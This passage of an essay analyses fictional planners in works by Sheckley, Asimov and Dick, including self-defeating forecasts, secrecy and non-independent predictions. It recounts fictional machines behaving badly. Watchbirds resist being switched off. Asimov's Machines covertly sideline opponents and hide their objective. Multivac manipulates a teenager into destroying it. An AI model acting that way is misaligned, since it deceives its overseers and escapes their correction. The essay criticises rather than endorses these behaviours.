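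The watchbirds also resist correction. Once they count themselves as living organisms, they treat an engineer who switches one off as a murderer. They lack the uncertainty about their objective that leads the system in the off-switch game to defer to a person.

An optimiser that can widen its own definition may well widen it too far, but Sheckley has to make everyone careless twice to reach his ending. The designers give the armed watchbirds no remote control, and the government puts them into every city and town at once. When the watchbirds run wild, the same firms release armed "Hawks" to hunt them, again without restrictions, and the Hawks discover other living things to kill.

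### Forecasts that people must not hear

Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which ran in a magazine from 1942 to 1950 and later became three books, describe a careful planner, the mathematician Hari Seldon. He foresees the fall of a galactic empire, followed by 30,000 years of disorder. He cannot prevent the fall, but he plans to shorten the disorder to 1,000 years by founding a colony, the Foundation, at the edge of the galaxy. His science, *psychohistory*, works only for very large populations, and only if they do not know what it predicts.

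The first condition relies on the law of large numbers. If each of a million people independently has an even chance of joining a revolt, the share who join will be within a tenth of a percentage point of 50% about 95 times in 100. The forecast's accuracy depends on that independence. If one speech raises everybody's chance to 60%, the forecast will be wrong by about ten points, however many people there are.

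In Isaac Asimov's Foundation series, the Mule, a mutant who can alter other people's emotions, conquers the Foundation. When its leaders gather to hear the message that its planner, Hari Seldon, recorded for that date, he describes a civil war that never happened. Seldon's plan had already survived one exceptional opponent. In an earlier story, a brilliant general attacks the Foundation and fails because no emperor can safely leave so successful a general in command. That pressure would apply to any general, so Seldon did not need to predict this one. The Mule escapes such pressures by making his followers loyal, so their decisions are no longer independent.

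Asimov's premises therefore imply that something like the Mule could wreck the plan. The Mule uses mind control, but 20 drivers who agree to switch off their apps together break the same assumption without it.

The second condition amounts to keeping the forecast private. Like Morgenstern, Asimov assumed that a public forecast would defeat itself, but Grunberg and Modigliani later showed that it need not. Seldon lets the colonists know that a plan exists, but he has arranged each crisis so that they have only one workable choice, which they will probably take whether or not they have heard the forecast. But knowing about the plan also makes them complacent, and by the time the Mule attacks, many expect Seldon to save them.

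Seldon has also left behind a hidden group of psychologists, the Second Foundation, who watch events and correct the plan. When the colonists learn the group exists, some rely on it and others set out to destroy it. To restore the ignorance the plan needs, the group sacrifices fifty of its members so that the colonists will believe they have destroyed it. The plan survives, but a secret minority now governs the colonists, who have had no chance to judge the plan's goal.

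### A forecast that reaches the man it names

The police in Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report* (1956) also rely on people not hearing forecasts about themselves. Three mutants called precogs foresee crimes at most a week or two ahead, and an agency called Precrime detains the people they identify before they act. Precrime has cut serious crime by 99.8%. Then its founder, John Anderton, finds a card that names him as the future killer of Leopold Kaplan, a retired general he has never heard of.

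Precrime acts when two of the three precogs agree. It borrowed this rule from engineers who check one computer against two others, on the grounds that two machines are unlikely to make the same mistake. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will be wrong together only 2.8% of the time. But the precogs' reports are not independent, because each later one takes the earlier ones into account:

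1. In the first report, Kaplan tries to overthrow the police and Anderton kills him.
2. In the second, Anderton has read the first report and decides to spare Kaplan.
3. In the third, he knows that Kaplan can use the second report to discredit Precrime, and kills him to save the agency.

The first and third reports agree that Anderton will kill Kaplan, so the machinery counts them as a majority. In a passage quoted in LitCharts' *The Minority Report*, Anderton calls the majority an illusion because the two precogs saw the same killing in "two totally different time-paths".

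Anderton acts as the third report predicted. If each report had given him a reason to do the opposite, the sequence could have gone on for ever, like the parking charge that swung between 10 and 0. It stops because hearing the third report does not change his mind, so its forecast stays correct.

In another passage that LitCharts quotes, Kaplan goes further and argues that every forecast has invalidated itself, so there would have been no crimes even if the police had arrested nobody. This does not follow. Anderton changed his mind because he had read his forecast, but the police arrest other suspects before they see theirs, so those forecasts cannot deter them. Dick also mentions a man who escaped the police five years earlier and committed a murder that the precogs had predicted in detail.

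Anderton's wife, Lisa, raises a better possibility, that the other prisoners might also have changed their minds if the police had told them the truth. Precrime's records cannot settle this, because an arrest prevents the murder whether or not the suspect would have gone through with it. Similarly, when a nurse's follow-up keeps a patient out of hospital, a correct forecast of readmission can look like a false alarm. Precrime could have warned some suspects and watched them, but Anderton dismisses the idea as too risky. Thousands of people have gone to the detention camp, and nobody knows how many of them a warning would have stopped.

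Classics of Science Fiction's *The Minority Report by Philip K. Dick* (2023) complains that the story has so many twists that it breaks down in confusion. That is a fair criticism of the conspiracy plot, in which Anderton suspects his assistant, his wife and the army in turn, but the logic of the three reports does not depend on that plot. It relies instead on the suspect happening to be the head of the police, because few other people could have seen the card in time.

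### Planners that expect disobedience

In Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950), four Machines plan the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, is worried about some small failures, such as a canal in Mexico that is two months late and a steel company that has produced too much. He finds that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, were involved in several of these cases. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' instructions and wants to ban the group.

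The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him that nobody can disobey the Machines in any way that matters, because they use each act of disobedience as data for the next decision. If a manager always makes 10% less steel than a Machine tells him to, and the world needs 90 tons from him, the Machine tells him to make 100. The town does the same with its car park when it accounts for drivers' responses before setting the charge.

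The method works only while the manager keeps to his habit. If he learns that the Machine inflates his orders, he can cut them by 20%, and the Machine then has to predict that as well. Asimov's Machines help to prevent this by refusing to explain themselves. A planner that allows for people's responses therefore also needs some secrecy, at least when those people want to defeat the plan.

Calvin believes the Machines are causing the failures deliberately. They must not let humanity come to harm, and they expect that losing them would harm it, so they are quietly moving their opponents into jobs with less influence. This is a gentle form of the suppression a planner may choose when it foresees resistance. Byerley's simpler explanation was that people who ignore a perfect planner get poor results. Both explanations predict that the Society's members will do badly, and Calvin concedes that hers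 is a guess. Byerley could compare them by looking at members who had followed their instructions exactly. If he is right, those members should have prospered.

The Machines succeed because Asimov makes them almost infallible, but the officials Byerley interviews give several reasons to doubt that they are. Hiram Mackenzie, who oversees the Northern Region, describes cotton buyers who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft and feeling it. They cannot explain what they are testing for, so nobody can supply the Machines with the data. Scott described this kind of knowledge as *metis* 48 years later. Another official recalls a labour shortage in Mexico that arose because too few women lived near the site, a fact nobody had thought to enter into the Machine.

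Mackenzie is nevertheless sure that false data cannot mislead the Machines, because they reject any figure that conflicts with the rest of their data, such as an average July temperature of 57°F in Iowa. He adds that nobody could invent false figures consistent enough to get through. The Malaysian rice farmers came close to doing so by understating both their land and their harvests. Such a filter might also reject the first signs that people had changed their behaviour.

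Even if the Machines predict people perfectly, nobody can check their objective. Calvin suggests that the best future for humanity might be a farming society, a wholly urban one or even a caste system. She thinks the Machines would bring it about without telling people, because people would resist the change. Byerley is horrified by this idea, but Calvin finds it wonderful.

Asimov returned to the subject in *All the Troubles of the World* (1958), where a computer called Multivac holds data on every adult and forecasts crimes so that officials can prevent them. It names Joseph Manners, but when officials confine him to his house, the probability of the crime rises. Multivac has named him because it files children's data under their parents' names, and the real danger is his teenage son. The son asks Multivac how to free his father, and it gives him instructions that would destroy the computer.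 Officials stop him just in time, and when they ask Multivac what it wants, it replies that it wants to die.

The arrest gives the son his motive, so the policy helps cause the crime it was meant to prevent. That part of the story would work with an ordinary police computer and an angry family. But Multivac misjudges no one. It predicts what the son will do and uses him for a purpose its owners do not share. Asimov's only explanation, given in a good last line, is that Multivac is tired of bearing the world's troubles, which is a weak account of why it acts this way.

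### How the stories compare

| Work | How the planners treat people's response | Main fault | What the plot has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Notes from the Underground* | Ignore it | Objective omits free choice, so the model of people does too | Followers for the rebel |
| *Player Piano* | Ignore it | Objective omits useful work | A revolt without hope of success |
| *Watchbird* | Misread it | Objective defines murder too broadly | Machines that nobody can switch off remotely |
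| *Foundation* stories | Hide the forecast, then correct the plan in secret | Human model assumes independent decisions | Mind control |
| *The Minority Report* | Hide the forecast | Human model omits what people do once warned | A suspect who runs the police |
| *The Evitable Conflict* | Absorb it | Nobody can check the objective | Nearly infallible Machines |
| *All the Troubles of the World* | Absorb it and exploit it | The computer's objective differs from its owners' | A computer that wants to die |

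The planners who ignore or misread how people respond to their plans end up facing revolt or famine, or would if the underground man were right. Those who hide their forecasts or absorb the response last longer, but the people they govern have less say. No planner in these stories tries to publish a forecast that allows for its own effect, although theory shows that such forecasts often exist, and none shows people a draft of the plan and asks what they would do. Either approach might have avoided the trouble.

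### Whether stories count as evidence

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to drawing lessons from fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). Authors choose events that will hold a reader's attention, so stories are weak evidence of what usually happens. Yudkowsky complained that people discussing artificial intelligence cited films such as *The Matrix* as if they were historical cases. Even someone who remembers that a film is invented may start from its version of the future and adjust it slightly, without asking why that version deserved attention.

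The two versions of Dick's plot support him. SF Encyclopedia's *Minority Report* describes Steven Spielberg's 2002 film as a huge expansion of the short story. In the film, the government closes Precrime and frees the prisoners, whereas in the story Anderton commits a murder to keep Precrime open, and it survives. Each ending was a writer's decision, so neither is evidence about predictive policing. Scott's selection of failed plans had a similar weakness, although the disasters he described did happen.

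Stories cannot be used to estimate how often plans fail, because novelists have little reason to write about plans that work, such as a successful vaccination campaign. A person who learned about planning from fiction would expect nearly every plan to end in tyranny or ruin.

This objection is weaker when a writer uses a story to describe a mechanism. The tax agency with 200 audits is also invented, but it is useful because readers can check that the result follows from the assumptions, then change a number and recalculate. Novels rarely give numbers, and they mix the assumptions that matter with many that don't. Readers can still ask whether a novel's ending follows from its premises and whether those premises hold anywhere outside the book.

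Some of these mechanisms are specific enough to test. The underground man claims that people will act against their own interests to defy a prediction. Researchers could use a model to predict which of two payments each volunteer will choose, show the prediction to a random half of them, and count how many in each half take the smaller sum. If both halves took it equally often, that would be evidence against his claim, at least for small sums of money. If the informed half took it more often, the difference would give planners a first estimate of how many people behave as he describes.
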